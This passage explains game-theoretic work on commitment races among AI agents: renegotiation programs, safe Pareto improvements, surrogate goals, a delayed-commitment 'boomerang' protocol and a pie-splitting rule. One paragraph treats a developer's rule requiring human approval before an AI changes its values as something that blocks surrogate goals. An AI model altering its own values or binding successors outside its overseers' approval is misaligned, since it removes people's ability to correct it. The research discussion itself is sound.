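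The programs still have to propose the same outcome, so the bargaining problem could recur. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Under certain conditions, each player then prefers a program that helps guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff that player would get in any Pareto-optimal outcome.

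This minimum is 1 for each owner in the meeting example. In chicken, it is −1, the payoff of a driver who swerves while the other goes straight. Two drivers whose defaults would lead to a crash therefore each get at least −1 instead of −10.

Ann has a reason not to offer Bob a fallback worth more than −1 to him, which is what he would get by giving way. If the fallback were worth 0 to him, he would do better by clashing than by giving way, so the offer would encourage him to insist. If the drivers can only swerve or go straight, a lottery in which both swerve 90% of the time and crash 10% of the time gives each of them exactly −1. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players can fail to improve on the minimum even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

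The players don't need the same prior, and two updateless agents choosing policies from different priors are in much the same position. But the other conditions are strict. The players submit their programs simultaneously, know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code exactly. Each must be certain that if it accepts more outcomes of this minimum kind, the other won't respond by accepting fewer. The proof also assumes that players add an outcome to their set when this doesn't change their expected payoff. They need a common rule for choosing from the overlap between their sets, but they have no reason to fight over it, because a player can compensate for any rule by changing its set.

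### The agenda of April 2026

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, is about AI systems that can bind themselves or their successors. For example, two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could add a clause that withdraws its demand if the two demands are incompatible. But each might leave the clause out for fear that the other would exploit it by demanding more. DiGiovanni also treats a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment.

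Besides renegotiation, he discusses surrogate goals. An agent gives its successor a new goal so that threats will target that goal instead of the original one. Suppose a blackmailer could threaten to burn down the agent's warehouse. The agent builds a successor that minds losing a worthless shed slightly more than losing the warehouse. The blackmailer now does better to threaten the shed. The successor gives in about as often as it would have for the warehouse, but if it refuses, only the shed burns.

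DiGiovanni expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not think this is overwhelmingly likely. AI systems or their developers might rule out these improvements by accident. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. It says that, anecdotally, models mostly reason poorly about the subject.

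An agent might also choose not to take part because it worries that others will bargain harder against it, whether or not they take part themselves, or that they will insist on a different improvement. The 2024 results address all these worries, but only under the conditions above. DiGiovanni adds that agents may judge each other by crude signals, such as whether the other uses safe Pareto improvements, and bargain harder against those that do. He also reports that one of the paper's programs is flawed because it offers its fallback to every program of the right type, however aggressive, so the other side has little to lose by demanding more. He thinks a conditional offer would fix this but hasn't confirmed it formally.

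Even an agent that never changes its demands in response to its counterpart may have chosen them with renegotiation in mind. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60 percent whether or not its counterpart takes part in renegotiation, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known that its counterpart wouldn't. The counterpart loses nothing by taking part, since it faces the same demand either way. But the agent chose the higher demand because renegotiation might make conflict less damaging. DiGiovanni leaves open whether agents need to rule this out.

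An updateless agent is especially prone to this problem because it chooses its demands from a prior that includes the chance of renegotiation. In the earlier game of chicken, each driver was 80 percent sure that the other would swerve, and both swerved and got 0. Now suppose each believes that, with probability g, renegotiation would raise the payoff of a crash from −10 to −1. If g is above 5/9 (about 56 percent), going straight has the higher expected payoff, so both go straight. Even if renegotiation works, they get −1 each instead of 0.

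Renegotiation makes a clash between incompatible demands less harmful, but doesn't stop agents from making those demands. An agent that has already fixed its demand can still adopt renegotiation if it remains free to choose what happens after a clash, but not if it has committed to crash. Agents may have to adopt surrogate goals even earlier. DiGiovanni notes an argument that these goals work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

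### Commitments that come back

Another proposal, the boomerang protocol, is meant to stop the drivers from crashing at all. A commitment under it is like a steering wheel that flies back after the driver throws it out of the window, giving them one last chance to catch it. In the designer's version of chicken, a crash is worth −100 to each driver, swerving is worth −20, and going straight while the other swerves is worth 10.

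The drivers make their commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each commitment was made. With a delay of one minute, the protocol works like this:

1. Ann commits to going straight one second after the start. Bob makes the same commitment a second later, before he notices hers. Neither commitment is binding yet.
2. During the delay, each driver decides whether to keep or withdraw the commitment and sends this decision in scrambled form. Others can't read it yet, but they can later check that the driver hasn't changed it.
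3. Bob's deadline comes after Ann's, so his decision may depend on hers. Hers may not depend on his. Bob decides to withdraw if Ann keeps her commitment, and Ann decides to keep it.
4. After the deadlines, both reveal their decisions. Ann's commitment becomes binding, Bob's lapses, and he swerves.

Bob could instead decide to go straight whatever Ann does, hoping to scare her into withdrawing. Assuming she would never withdraw if he gave way, this is worthwhile only if he thinks it has more than an 8/11 chance (about 73 percent) of making her withdraw.

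An extra rule lets the drivers look for a better outcome. Before the first deadline, Bob offers to stop, declare Ann the braver driver and pay her one unit if she withdraws her commitment and stops too. He would then get −1 instead of −20, and she would get 11 instead of 10. Bob's offer becomes binding only after Ann's deadline, so her decision normally couldn't depend on it. The extra rule lets it do so if Bob gives permission and Ann accepts. She may refuse, because an agent that can't respond to offers is harder to pressure.

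Each step could start a new race, and most of the rules are meant to prevent one. Drivers would race to end the delay if they could shorten it, so its length is fixed. They might also reveal a decision early to frighten the other side, so anyone who learns it before the deadline can cancel the commitment. Sending the scrambled decision quickly would hint at determination, so drivers must wait before sending it. Ann and Bob could haggle over his offer until the last moment, so the designer suggests a cut-off for new offers. The designer accepts that drivers will still race to publish first, and hopes that speed will stop mattering once that race is over.

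The designer also lists problems without a firm solution. A driver could publicly announce a decision, then pay a reliable intermediary to encrypt and submit it. As long as the intermediary keeps the key secret, nobody can cancel the commitment by proving what the decision is, yet everyone may believe the announcement. A driver might also refuse to give way in order to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this, but would also destroy good reputations.

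Even if Bob's decision is scrambled, Ann may be able to work out from his code, before he reveals anything, whether he will give way. If an updateless Bob expects her to do this, and to withdraw if he is stubborn, he has the same reason to go straight as in ordinary chicken. The protocol therefore works best for agents that learn about each other mainly through the system.

The designer thinks the hardest part is getting agents to use the system instead of committing elsewhere. An agent that has already committed outside the system has nothing to gain from a delay, and may get its way against members who can still withdraw. Members could penalise outside commitments, but each would prefer to leave that to the others. The designer therefore suggests introducing the system early, before agents know which of them it would disadvantage.

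### Claims that overlap a little

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a rule that works without any shared system. This is the rule under which two agents that each claimed 51 percent of a pie ended up with 47 percent each. Each agent destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 percent, plus some more because it got less than it claimed. If their claims add up to less than the whole pie, each takes just under half of what is left.

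The extra destruction is meant to discourage reckless claims. Suppose Bob claims 70 percent in the hope that Ann has claimed only 30. If he is right, he gets 70. If she has claimed 51 and destroys only what he takes beyond 49, he still keeps 49, so he does no worse than he would have with any lower claim. If both apply the full rule, including the extra destruction, he ends up with 28 percent and Ann with 9.

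The author claimed less for the rule after finding the flaw involving opponents that committed without considering how anyone would respond. If agents race to commit anyway and their claims overlap slightly, the rule can keep the clash from becoming a disaster, but it doesn't prevent the clash. It also still requires both sides to guess each other's claims fairly well and to punish in similar ways.

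The pie example also shows why the flaw is hard to remove. Suppose Bob committed to claiming 70 percent, and to the same penalties, before he could take Ann's response into account, and can no longer lower his claim. Ann gets 9 percent if she applies the rule to him and 30 percent if she makes an exception and lets him keep the 70, so she has a reason to make the exception.
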